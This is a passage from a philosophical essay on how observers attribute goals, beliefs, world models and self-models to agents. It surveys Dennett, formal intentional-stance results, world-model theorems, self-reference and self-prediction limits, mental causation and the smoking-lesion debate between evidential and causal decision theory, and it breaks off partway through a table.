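Dennett would reject the anti-rational planner from the start. An observer who takes the intentional stance asks what a rational agent in the system's position ought to believe and want, and predicts that the system will act accordingly. This stance assumes rationality, which in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms is a normative assumption. By contrast, an observer who takes the physical stance predicts the system's behaviour from the laws that govern its parts.

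In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that such attributions can capture something real. He held that data contain a pattern if they can be described more compactly than by listing every element. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, in which someone could in principle build a chess-playing computer. An observer could predict the computer's moves by computing every cell, or by working out what a good player would do, which is far less work but sometimes gives the wrong answer. Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own errors, and that there might be no further fact about which was right.

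Dennett's test compares a description of the agent's aims with a description of its parts, and the description of its aims may well be far shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann's descriptions all start from the policy, which is already short compared with a description of the agent's parts. So compactness can be a good reason to say that an agent has some goal and still leave several candidates for what that goal is.

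McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, turn part of Dennett's idea into mathematics, with the proofs in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). They define a teleo-environment as an imagined environment with a goal built into it. It takes in the system's actions and returns sensor readings. At each step it also produces a signal for whether success has occurred, which the system never receives. If the system's policy maximises the probability of at least one success there, an observer may describe the system as if it believed it was in that environment and wanted success. The system's real surroundings don't affect whether this description fits, because the imagined environment represents the beliefs attributed to the system. The observer attributes beliefs and goals together, and the same policy usually fits many combinations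 of them.

Every system's policy is optimal for at least one goal, because some goals are met whatever the system does. No policy can do better than any other at such a goal, so the system's own policy is among the best. Attributing a goal of this kind fits a rock as well as a person, and it doesn't help to predict what either will do.

Under some less trivial packages, only one policy is best. McGregor and colleagues prove that such a package exists for every deterministic system and for no others. For the blue-minimizing robot, the package could include an environment that shows it random camera images. A lamp out of its sight has an even chance of lighting at each step, as long as the robot has always fired exactly when its program requires. After one departure from the program, the lamp never lights again. The robot's own policy is the single best one because it makes success certain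 in the long run, while any other policy has some chance of failing.

A system that acts at random cannot have a package of this kind. Suppose it tosses a coin to choose between coffee and tea. Its chance of success is the average of its chances with coffee and with tea. If that average is the highest chance available, then coffee alone and tea alone must do just as well, so the coin-tossing policy is not uniquely best.

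We therefore cannot identify agents by asking whether a system can be described in terms of goals and beliefs. The robot with the lamp passes this test because it can be described as believing that it must do exactly what it does or lose everything. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such a description is ever useful, and they acknowledge that their framework cannot yet rank descriptions by how natural or productive they are, as Dennett's argument requires.

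They suspect that limits on an agent's abilities will provide it, and give an example in which such limits matter. To get home, a driver has to pass one motorway exit and take the next, but the exits look alike and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never does, he misses the right one. If he turns off with probability one half at each exit, he gets home a quarter of the time, which is the best a driver without memory can do. So a random policy can be uniquely the best among policies that need no memory.

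Their most surprising result is that the attributed beliefs must in general be updated on the assumption that success has not yet occurred, even if it has, as well as on what the system has done and sensed. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering. It differs from the usual application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, which would use only what the system has done and sensed. In their example, the first step leads with probability 0.9 to environment X, with success on the way, and otherwise to environment Y, without success. The system cannot tell X from Y. Action A would bring success in X, and action B would bring it in Y. Since only one success counts, the best policy is to choose B, even though X is nine times as likely.

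An observer using value-laden filtering would say that the system is now certain it is in Y. Another observer could say that it thinks X is 90 per cent likely but has nothing left to gain there. McGregor and colleagues prove that a description like the second, with ordinary Bayesian updating, always exists when the policy is optimal. The two observers agree on everything the system will do but disagree about what it believes, because the first includes in the system's belief what the second includes in its goal.

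### Tests that look at internal states

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, require the intentional stance to fit what happens inside the system. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent has to collect rewards with only partial information about the state of its world. The observer proposes a POMDP and a map that assigns each internal state of the system a set of probabilities for the hidden state of the world. For the proposal to hold, when an input moves the system to a new internal state, the new state's probabilities must be those that Bayes' rule gives. The system's output must also always be the best action given the current probabilities.

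They illustrate this with a machine that stores a single number between 0 and 1, which they read as its degree of belief that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. The machine performs action 1 if the number is below 0.1188, and action 2 otherwise. Suppose the number is 1, so the machine performs action 2, and it then receives input 1. Its program changes the number to about 0.69. In the proposed problem, action 2 makes the hidden state equally likely to be 1 or 2, and input 1 has a probability of 0.9 if the state is 1 and 0.4 if it is 2. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the state is 1 is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.20), which is also about 0.69.

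The condition on internal states can exclude machines that behave optimally. Suppose the same action is always best in a problem, even though new information about the hidden state keeps arriving. A machine with only one internal state can always take that action. But a single state cannot represent a belief that keeps changing, so the machine fails the condition for that problem.

A machine that fails the test for one problem may still pass it for another, so trivial descriptions are possible again. For any deterministic machine, an observer can propose a world whose hidden state is a copy of the machine's own internal state, with a reward for whatever the machine does in that state. The machine then meets both conditions. McGregor and colleagues likewise note that the conditions for a consistent Bayesian reading are fairly weak and that such readings are not unique. The test is therefore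 better for checking a specific claim, such as "this number is its belief that it will rain", than for finding out whether a machine has beliefs and goals. It also requires exact Bayesian updating, which would exclude people.

### When competent behaviour requires a model of the world

These results show that an agent's goals and beliefs cannot be fully determined from its behaviour alone. However, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent performs well enough on enough tasks, it must have learned an accurate model of its environment, which its policy contains.

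The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the full state, the probabilities of what follows each action never change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent's policy is deterministic and takes the history and a goal as inputs. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state eventually and another immediately afterwards, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the permitted failure rate.

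A world model, in their sense, is an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They show how to compute such an estimate from the policy alone, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for agents that can handle goals of depth 101, and about 0.02 at depth 1,001.

The method is to ask the agent to choose between bets. Suppose each pull of a lever opens a door with probability 0.3, and the door then swings shut. The agent's goal is either to press a green button and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pulls, or to press a red button and then have it open more than k times. When k is 29, the door has about a 54 per cent chance of opening more than 29 times, so a perfect agent presses red. When k is 30, the door has about a 55 per cent chance of opening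 at most 30 times, so the agent presses green. The switch at 30 shows that the door opens on about 30 pulls in 100. The agent never has to report a probability, because it can choose well only if its choices depend on the right one.

Richens and colleagues also prove that this reasoning fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Even if such an agent is perfect, its policy may contain no information about the probabilities. They tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

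*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random, provided δ is below one half. An agent allowed to do only half as well as possible could press each button half the time and so reveal nothing. For deterministic agents, Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Offered a choice between one opening and three failures in a row, a perfect agent compares 0.3 with 0.7³ = 0.343 and bets on the failures, so P must be below about 0.32. With four failures instead of three, it bets on the opening, so P must be above about 0.28.

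Oddly, the extension to agents that cannot see the full state applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the best policy for the goals in the proof is to choose the right first action and then move at random, so the agent can achieve a goal without finding out that it has. If the goals were about what the agent observes instead of the true state, the agent would not need to know the underlying world.

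These theorems recover the true probabilities because Richens and colleagues assume that the agent succeeds, whereas Savage's method assigns beliefs to any agent with suitable preferences, however mistaken the agent may be about the world. Richens and colleagues show only that the policy contains this information, and they say explicitly that this does not show that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous version of the table reader, with the right action listed for every history and goal, would satisfy the theorem's assumptions. One could extract the door's probability from the table by asking about bets, although no part of the table is a model of the door.

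Having a world model is also different from having a preference. Richens and colleagues point out that planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model, and their own method derives a model from a policy and a goal that the experimenter supplies. An agent that wants a door open and one that wants it shut need the same facts about the lever that controls it, so knowing that an agent has those facts doesn't show which it wants.

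A model of this kind is not a self-model either, because it gives the probability of each result if the agent pulls the lever but contains nothing about whether the agent will pull it. Like Alexei at his video game, the agent in the theorem is outside the environment it has learned about. If its hardware were counted among the states of the world, an accurate world model would have to cover the agent too, but the proof would no longer apply. The proof assumes that every state can be reached from every other, and an agent with breakable parts can enter states from which it never returns.

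## Whether a low-level description contains the self-model

An agent that models its own hardware must also model the model stored there. This need not lead to an endless series of models within models, because a program can contain its own full text. But an agent generally cannot hold a complete record of its current state. These facts don't determine whether an outsider with a low-level description of an agent thereby has its self-model, which depends on how the outsider may interpret the description.

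### Programs that contain their own text

The following program has two parts, an instruction and a stored text.

> Print the text below without its quotation marks, then print it again with them.
>
> "Print the text below without its quotation marks, then print it again with them."

A computer that follows the instruction first prints the stored text without quotation marks, which reproduces the first line. It then prints the same text with quotation marks, which reproduces the second line and completes the copy of the program. Douglas Hofstadter named such programs quines, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979).

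The stored text describes only the first line. The program makes the second line by putting quotation marks around words it already has, so it doesn't need a third line to describe the stored text, or a fourth to describe the third.

Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can do much more with its own text than print it. His recursion theorem concerns any computable procedure Q that takes two inputs, the text of a program and some further data y. For every such Q there is a program p for which

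p(y) = Q(p, y).

Running p on y gives the same result as running Q on p's own text and y, and if Q never finishes on those inputs, neither does p. To build p, a programmer can change the self-printing program so that it assembles the two lines in memory instead of printing them, then applies Q to the result. Q might count the letters, look for errors, or run the program on different data.

The table reader, the machine that looks up its drink in a table, could use this method to learn about itself. If its owner asks on an ordinary morning what it would pick before a meeting, it can run a copy of itself with the calendar changed and report the result, tea. This report would be right, unlike the ranking in its self-model. With the source code, Alexander's side module could have avoided its mistake about the blue-minimizing robot in the same way.

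A program that has to finish simulating itself in its present situation before it picks a drink will never pick one, because the copy has to simulate a further copy first, and so on. The table reader can avoid this by looking up the row. Access to its own text also doesn't let a program prove that all its proofs are reliable, because of a limit connected with Löb's theorem.

Kleene's theorem is about the text of a program, which stays the same while the program runs. The program's working memory changes at every step, and the theorem doesn't imply that a program can keep a full record of it.

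### Records of one's own present state

Suppose a machine has three bits of memory and uses the first two as a record of its own state. The machine has 2³ = 8 possible states, but the record has only 2² = 4 possible values. The record is 01 in both state 010 and state 011, so the record doesn't distinguish them. A larger record has the same limitation. If it takes up 990 of a machine's 1,000 bits, each of its values corresponds to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states.

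This argument assumes that the bits outside the record can vary independently of those inside it. If the wiring always kept the third bit equal to the first, the machine would have only four possible states, and two bits would be enough to identify them. The self-printing program relies on a similar redundancy, since its second line is a copy of the first.

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved more generally that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they develop deterministically or at random. The argument relies on two states of the whole system that differ outside the observer but are the same within it, so it doesn't require counting states. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) disputes one of Breuer's conclusions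 about quantum measurement, but attributes the classical result to the observer having fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system.

A self-model usually leaves out far more than this theorem requires. According to *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026), a self-model that works with a limited set of stable states cannot distinguish the many microscopic states underlying each one. A memory chip, for instance, registers the same bit for many different arrangements of its electrons.

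An agent might try to overcome such limits by measuring itself. *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (2024) examines this in a simplified classical physics, where an agent consists of particles and can read only some of their properties, such as their positions. The unknown momentum of one of its own particles disturbs its measurement of another object. To correct for the disturbance, the agent can measure that momentum with another particle, but that particle's momentum is unknown too. Each further measurement only moves the uncertainty to another particle.

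*The View from Within* (Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves, 2026) considers an agent in this toy physics whose record is its own complete physical state. Such an agent has full self-knowledge by assumption, but only in the sense that a rock also has a complete record of itself. This doesn't conflict with Breuer, because no smaller part of the agent has to represent the whole. Even with full self-knowledge, the agent can't learn everything about other objects if its measurements have to be repeatable, meaning that a second measurement gives the same result. An agent with only partial information about the starting state of its measuring apparatus can learn at most half of an object's variables.

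These limits don't prevent an agent from having an accurate model of its preferences. The calculator could easily keep a second copy of its taste scores and caffeine penalties in a self-model, though the copy would not describe the circuits that hold it.

### Predictions that the chooser hears

An agent's model of itself may include what it will do next. In 1950 Karl Popper argued that a predicting machine cannot fully predict its own future, even in a world of classical physics. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, distinguish three arguments in his paper. Two are that a physical predictor cannot describe its own act of describing, and that it cannot contain enough information about itself. Both assume a predictor with finite resources. *The Open Universe*, a London Review of Books review of a later book by Popper, contains a similar argument that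 no calculator smaller than the universe could hold the information needed to predict it.

In his other argument, Popper used Gödel's incompleteness theorems to suggest that a computer cannot predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain mathematical question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that one could build a predictor that rejects mathematical questions with an error message. The error message is a physical event, and the machine could predict it.

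Donald MacKay argued in 1960 that a person's choice is logically indeterminate for that person until they make it, even if their brain is deterministic. His argument doesn't depend on a shortage of memory. It assumes that any change in what a person believes involves a change in their brain. Suppose a scientist reads the complete state of Anna's brain and calculates that she will choose tea. The calculation describes a brain that doesn't yet contain the belief "I am going to choose tea". If Anna hears the prediction and accepts it, her brain changes, and the calculation no longer describes it. She may still choose tea, but the calculation no longer shows that she will.

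MacKay counted a prediction as true only if it would hold whether or not the chooser heard and believed it. Rummens and Cuypers find this implausible, because a future event normally depends on what happens before it. Without that requirement, whether Anna could correctly accept a prediction depends on how she responds to it. If P is the prediction she hears and f(P) is what she then does, the prediction is correct only if P = f(P). With two drinks to choose from, there are four possible functions f.

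| Chooser | Told "coffee" | Told "tea" | Predictions that would come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always has coffee | coffee | coffee | coffee |
| Always has tea | tea | tea | tea |
| Goes along with the prediction | coffee | tea | both |
| Defies the prediction | tea | coffee | neither |

Rummens and Cuypers concentrate on the defiant chooser and think that P = f(P) will generally have no solution. The table doesn't support this, since only one of the four responses rules out a correct prediction. With three drinks, 19 of the 27 possible responses allow at least one correct prediction. These counts don't show how common each response is in real agents, but we can't assume that hearing a prediction usually makes it false. If choosers may randomise and predictions may be probabilities, there can be a consistent prediction even for a defiant agent. Reflective oracles are based on this idea.

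A computer that outputs 1 when it receives 0, and 0 when it receives 1, can be a defiant chooser without free will. If the predictor has to print its prediction at a fixed time before the choice, faster calculation or more knowledge doesn't help. Suppose it prints 0 whenever it can't find a correct answer. The defiant machine then chooses 1. An observer outside the universe could work this out in advance, and Rummens and Cuypers point out that the predictor could too. But if it printed 1 instead, the prediction would still be wrong, because the machine would read it and choose 0.

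Izolda Takács goes much further and concludes from the paradox that determinism contradicts itself. But in the case Rummens and Cuypers describe, the laws determine both the printed number and the chosen number without contradiction. A contradiction arises only if the two numbers must also be the same.

An agent can face this problem even when no second agent defies it. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proved limits on prediction, observation and memory that hold whatever the laws of physics are. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) illustrates one of them with Laplace, who imagined an intellect that could predict everything. In the morning, someone asks Laplace whether at noon he will be thinking something other than "yes" in answer to this question. If he is thinking "yes" at noon, the right answer was "no", and if he is thinking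 "no", the right answer was "yes". The result assumes that his answer is part of the world the question is about. Adding a second intellect wouldn't remove the difficulty, because one could ask the same kind of question about the pair.

A defiant agent that reads its self-model before choosing therefore cannot keep a correct forecast of its next choice in that model. But the model can correctly describe the agent's policy, which is to do the opposite of what it predicts, and that description remains accurate after the agent reads it.

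### Finding a self-model among the bits

Suppose an engineer prints out every bit in the table reader's memory. The printout includes the bits 00, 01 and 10, in that order, which are the self-model's ranking of coffee, tea and cocoa. But no other bit in the printout shows that 00 stands for coffee, or that the order is a ranking rather than, say, a shopping list. To find the self-model, the engineer needs a mapping from physical states to what they represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out a similar gap in computer science, where the mathematical theory of computation doesn't specify when a physical system runs a given algorithm.

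If any mapping is acceptable, there are far too many self-models. A rock warming in the sun passes through four temperatures. An onlooker could label them "reads the calendar", "checks the stock", "finds the row" and "picks tea", and claim that the rock has run the table reader's program. Other labels would give the rock a self-model that ranks cocoa first. Hilary Putnam's general version of this argument, described in *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013), covers every ordinary open system and every finite automaton without input and output. *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, a blog post, gives the example of a piece of the Berlin Wall, which on this view runs Microsoft Word. Almost everyone who writes on the subject rejects this view because it makes it trivial to say that something computes.

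A common reply is that the mapping must also be correct for what would have happened otherwise. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains that a system multiplies only if the same mapping consistently gives the right product for other inputs too, so one run that can be read as 3 × 3 = 9 isn't enough. The rock fails this test because nothing in it would have gone differently if there had been no meeting. A printout of the bits at one moment doesn't show what the machine would have done with other inputs, so by this standard a low-level description must also include the wiring, or the laws by which each state leads to the next.

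Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state this requirement precisely. They treat both the physical system and the algorithm as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for how each depends on others. The system implements the algorithm if a suitable mapping translates the result of every relevant change to the system into the result of making the corresponding change to the algorithm.

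In one of their examples, an algorithm decides whether two pairs of items are either both matched or both mismatched. A small neural network does the same with numbers. For the first pair, x and y, one unit computes max(0, x − y) and another computes max(0, y − x). Both units are 0 exactly when x = y, so together they correspond to the algorithm's step "the first pair matches". An experimenter can test this by setting both units to 0 when x and y differ. The rest of the network then behaves as though x and y were equal.

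In networks that had learned the task through training, researchers could not find groups of units that matched the algorithm's steps. They found the steps only after rotating the axes used to measure a layer's activity, so that each new axis combined several units. A trained agent's self-model might be spread across units in the same way, so an engineer who checked the units one by one could miss it.

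Even the causal condition is too permissive if the translation can be arbitrarily complex. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can then be mapped to any algorithm. Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear translations, such as rotations. But this restriction can exclude real structure, since Geiger and colleagues report small networks that stored sequences in a clearly non-linear form.

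The low-level description doesn't include a rule for which translations to allow, but the choice isn't arbitrary, because a good translation, once fixed, keeps predicting how the system will respond to new inputs and alterations. For the rock, the onlooker has to invent new labels for every case. Geiger and colleagues likewise think questions about mappings are best studied in connection with prediction and generalisation.

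Finding the right variables doesn't show that they represent anything. Geiger and colleagues adopt three criteria from Harding: a state represents something in a task if the state carries information about that thing, the system uses that information for the task, and the state could be wrong. Suppose the table reader forms its ranking from a record of its ordinary-day picks and consults the ranking whenever its owner asks what it wants. The ranking then carries information about the rows of the table, the machine uses that information to answer, and the ranking is wrong on meeting days.

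The ranking accurately represents what the machine picks on ordinary days, so someone could object that it is never wrong. Geiger and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for a network that nearly implements an algorithm, since the network always perfectly implements a more complicated algorithm that includes the mistakes. They suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, for example if the larger system treats departures from it as errors. The table reader also consults its ranking on meeting days, which is a reason to interpret the ranking as covering every day. The reason would be stronger if the machine corrected the ranking after each wrong answer.

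A self-model is easier to identify in a low-level description of an agent than a model of the outside world is, because the description can also contain what the self-model represents. An observer who wants to know whether a state represents rain has to look at the weather as well as the agent. The table reader's ranking is in the same printout as the rows it is about, so an engineer can compare the two, alter one and see whether the other changes too. This advantage doesn't extend to everything in a self-model. The side module's belief that it wants less blue in the world is partly about the world, so nobody could interpret it fully from the robot's circuits alone. Gonda and colleagues make the related point that someone can learn about an object from a physical record only if they also know how the interaction that produced the record works.

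### Self-reference and discarded information

In an exchange on LessWrong, one participant argued that the low-level world contains no self-reference. On this view, the universe is one causal graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. A mind inside the universe is too small to hold the whole graph, so it throws information away, and the simpler model that remains sometimes refers to itself.

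The table reader might rewrite its rows each month to match its ranking and also revise its ranking to fit its recent picks. January's ranking then affects February's rows, and February's picks affect March's ranking. No event affects itself. If an observer leaves out the dates, the ranking and the rows affect each other, which is a loop. A loop alone isn't self-reference, since a heater and its thermostat also form one, but the table reader's loop includes a ranking that represents the machine's own choices.

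Another participant asked why a compact model of the world should refer to itself. The reply was that a person's model of the world needs to include that person, and therefore the model. As in a self-printing program, the model can contain a reference to itself instead of another copy, and the person follows the reference only as far as a particular question requires. Some questions could never be answered this way, and it is an open problem which ones can be.

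The second participant suggested that people could treat themselves as black boxes. The first agreed that this was possible in theory, but thought people would still need to know how the box responds to its inputs in order to predict anything their actions affect. The first also thought people would want to learn from a scan of their own brain, which treating themselves as black boxes would prevent.

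Self-reference appears only in descriptions that leave out information, but this doesn't mean that the observer adds it to the agent. By Geiger and colleagues' test, the short model of the table reader is correct only if changing the ranking would change the later rows. That dependence must already hold in the low-level graph, and discarding the dates and electrons makes it easier to see.

### Whether the ranking causes anything

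Hofstadter gives a reason to think that a self-model can help explain an agent's behavior even if the low-level graph already accounts for every event. In *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), he imagines a network of spring-loaded dominoes that tests whether 641 is prime. One stretch of dominoes falls only if the network finds a divisor. Someone points to a domino in that stretch and asks why it never falls. One could answer that the domino before it never falls, or that 641 is prime. Both answers are true, but only the second helps the questioner predict what would happen with a different number.

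Hofstadter thinks of symbols in the brain as large patterns of neural activity. They relate to single neurons roughly as the fact that 641 is prime relates to single dominoes in a domino network that tests whether it is. In his view, a self is a brain's symbol for itself, which arises from the other symbols and also influences them. He calls this kind of structure a strange loop. Because only particles push anything at the lowest level, he also describes the "I" as a sort of illusion, though one that people can't do without.

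Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument turns that last point into an objection. Suppose the table reader answers "coffee" when its owner asks what it wants. The electrical states of its circuits were sufficient to cause the answer. The ranking depends on those states but, by assumption, is distinct from them. So the ranking didn't cause the answer, unless the answer had two separate sufficient causes, as when two bullets hit a victim at once. Kim aimed the argument at philosophers who hold that mental states depend on physical states without being identical to them. He thought beliefs and desires could still be causes if we define them by their roles and identify them, in each case, with the physical states that fill those roles.

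James Woodward's account of causation, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), suggests a different reply. On his view, one thing causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. Geiger and colleagues take the same approach. An engineer who changes the ranking to put tea first will get a different answer, so the ranking is a cause. A defender of Kim might ask for an experiment that changes the ranking without changing any circuit, but this is impossible because the ranking can't differ unless some circuit does. Michael Baumgartner objected that Woodward's original definition seemed to require this kind of control. Woodward later made explicit that experimenters need not hold fixed the physical states on which a variable depends.

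Christian List and Peter Menzies went further in a 2009 paper, arguing that sometimes the higher-level state is the cause and the exact physical state isn't. On their test, a cause has to make a difference, meaning that the effect occurs if the cause does and wouldn't have occurred without it. Suppose the table reader stores its first choice in three bits and goes by the majority, with 0 for coffee and 1 for tea. The bits are 000, and it answers "coffee". If the majority had been 1, it would have answered "tea", so having coffee in first place makes a difference. If the bits hadn't been exactly 000, the most similar alternatives are 001, 010 and 100, and the answer would still have been "coffee", so the exact pattern fails the test. If the table reader used a single bit, the bit and the first choice would always change together, and both would pass.

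Kim could reply that "at least two of the three bits are 0" is a physical fact, so the example gives no causal power to anything beyond the physical. He could also say that a cause has to produce its effect, not just make a difference to it. This is a disagreement about what causation is. Both sides expect the same result from flipping any of the bits, and they agree that an engineer who wants a different answer has to flip at least two.

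The test gives different results for preferences held in different agents' self-models. The side module's belief about blue causes none of the robot's shots. The table reader's ranking helps cause what the machine reports to its owner, but it helps cause the machine's own picks only if the monthly rewriting takes place. In that case, "it picked coffee because it ranks coffee first" avoids Beck's objection to explaining a choice by redescribing it, since the ranking existed before the pick and an engineer could have changed it. If the ranking changes, the machine still follows the old rows until the next rewriting.

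## Choosing without knowing one's own preferences

An agent can act on preferences that its self-model leaves out. The calculator would pick the same drinks if it had no self-model at all. But an agent that doesn't know its own preferences can learn about them from its actions. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should take this evidence into account, as well as an action's effects, when it chooses.

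### The smoking lesion

In a hypothetical world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but smokers still get cancer more often than other people because a certain lesion causes both cancer and a craving to smoke. Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed a case of this kind in 1978. Susan, who lives in this world, would enjoy a cigarette, wants to avoid cancer and doesn't know whether she has the lesion.

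Suppose half the population has the craving. The lesion is present in 80 per cent of people with the craving and 20 per cent of people without it. The lesion always causes cancer, and nothing else does. Ninety per cent of people with the craving smoke, as do 10 per cent of people without it. So 74 per cent of smokers and 26 per cent of non-smokers have the lesion. Smoking is worth 10 to Susan, and cancer is worth −100.

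According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the action with the best expected outcome, given that the agent performs it. If Susan learned only that she was going to smoke, she would expect 10 − 74 = −64. If she learned only that she wasn't, she would expect −26. So under EDT, she shouldn't smoke.

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the action whose causal effects are expected to be best. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives the value of an act A as

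U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A, K),

where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. Susan has two such hypotheses: either she has the lesion and will get cancer whatever she does, or she doesn't and won't. EDT replaces P(K) with P(K | A), the probability of K given that she performs A. CDT uses the probability she starts with, which is one half, so smoking is worth 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining is worth −50. Smoking would come out 10 ahead whatever probability she started with.

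Critics of EDT think that Susan should smoke, since giving up cigarettes will not remove a lesion. But the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a drawback of CDT too. Supporters of CDT have to hold that rational agents sometimes choose an undesirable act when a more desirable one is available, if we measure an act's desirability by how good an outcome one would expect on learning that it was done.

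### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells defended EDT in the early 1980s by arguing that Susan has more evidence than these figures assume. A lesion can influence a rational choice only through the chooser's beliefs and desires, and Susan can feel her craving. Among people with the craving, 80 per cent have the lesion whether or not they smoke, so once she takes the craving into account, her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Smoking is then worth 10 − 80 = −70 to her and abstaining is worth −80, so she should smoke according to EDT as well as CDT. Philosophers call this the tickle defence because it treats the craving as a kind of tickle that Susan can notice.

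The defence works only if Susan's self-model has access to the part of her mechanism that the lesion affects. If the craving influenced her without her feeling it, smoking would again be evidence of the lesion, and under EDT she should again abstain. Access to some of her desires wouldn't be enough if the lesion also influenced her choice in a way she couldn't detect.

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, discusses a general version of this idea in the forum post *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017). If an agent could take into account every input to its own decision process, EDT and CDT might always agree. Real agents often can't, and those using EDT then mistake a correlation for a reason to act. Agents using CDT avoid the mistake by ignoring the correlations that the missing inputs would have explained.

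Demski doesn't think the original smoking lesion supports this idea, because the case is badly specified. It assumes that people with the lesion smoke more, but if they all followed EDT, they would not smoke and the correlation would disappear. So he built a stronger version, a "steelman", in which the agents' own decision rule produces the correlation.

### Robots that don't know their own utility function

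Demski's robots each have two modules. The epistemic module contains the robot's beliefs about the world but has no access to its utility function. The decision module combines those beliefs with the utility function to calculate the value of each action. The epistemic module cannot observe this calculation, so it has no tickle to detect. The robot can therefore learn its preferences only from its actions, even though it uses them in every choice.

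A factory has built equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, while the other robots value it at −1 because cigarettes cost money. Every robot values its own destruction at −100. A hunter uses a list of serial numbers to destroy all the smoke-lovers, whether they smoke or not, and spares the rest. The robots know all this, but they don't know which type they are.

Suppose the robots follow EDT, except that each smokes at random 1 per cent of the time, as learning agents sometimes act at random to explore. With 10,000 robots of each type, about 100 of those that don't like smoking will smoke. If only 100 smoke-lovers also smoked, smoking would be no evidence of a robot's type. A smoke-lover would expect −40 from smoking and −50 from abstaining, so it would smoke. But if every smoke-lover smoked, a robot that smoked would almost certainly be a smoke-lover. A smoke-lover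 would then expect about −89 from smoking and 0 from abstaining, so it would abstain.

The population is stable when 150 smoke-lovers smoke, 1.5 times the exploration rate. The hunter then destroys 150 of the 250 smokers, or 60 per cent, and just under half of the non-smokers. A smoke-lover calculates the value of smoking as

0.6 × (−90) + 0.4 × 10 = −50,

and the value of abstaining as

0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50.

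One type of robot is indifferent between smoking and abstaining at a certain smoking rate, and Demski suggests that slight noise in the calculations could keep the rate there. The other robots expect −61 from smoking and −50 from abstaining, so they smoke only when exploring.

A reader of the post worked out the general result for a population in which a share n of the robots are smoke-lovers. When n is below 0.9, smoke-lovers smoke at 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²) times the exploration rate, which is 1.5 times when n is 0.5. When n is above 0.9, they smoke with probability 10 − 9/n, which is about 53 per cent when n is 0.95. The reader confirmed both formulas with a simulation.

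A smoke-lover that follows CDT assigns a probability of one half to its destruction whatever it does. It expects −40 from smoking and −50 from abstaining, so it smokes. This seems right, because the hunter destroys every smoke-lover anyway. The EDT smoke-lovers that abstain end up with −100 when they could have had −90.

Choosing a policy in advance doesn't help the EDT robots. Another reader suggested that they could rebuild themselves as CDT robots that consult their true utility function. But a robot that doesn't like smoking would refuse because, as far as it knows, the new robot might smoke. It would rather write a dislike of smoking into its successor, but that would be evidence of its type, just as abstaining is.

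Demski admitted that this is a bad way to build an agent, but he thought it was a plausible extrapolation of the AI systems of 2017 and a fair model of one kind of human ignorance about values. He left open whether the result supports CDT or only shows that designers should avoid agents that don't know their own utility function.

### Whether the calculation is consistent

One reader objected that the EDT calculation treats a smoke-lover as uncertain about its type when calculating the probability but uses its true type when calculating the utility. When a smoke-lover considers smoking, it assigns a probability of 0.4 to surviving and values that outcome at +10. But only robots that don't like smoking survive, and they value smoking at −1.

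A consistent calculation would use each type's utilities for the case in which the robot is that type. Both types of robot would then get the same answer, so neither could learn anything about itself from its choice. With equal numbers of each type, smoking would be worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining −50. Every robot would smoke, including those that don't like it. The correction removes the false evidence, but only by preventing a robot's preferences from affecting what it does.

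The reader also changed the payoffs to show that CDT can fail in the same way. These robots don't care whether they survive. Smoking gives a smoke-lover pleasure followed by a terrible illness, so smoking is worthwhile only for a smoke-lover that will die before falling ill.

| Robot | Smokes and is destroyed | Smokes and survives | Doesn't smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
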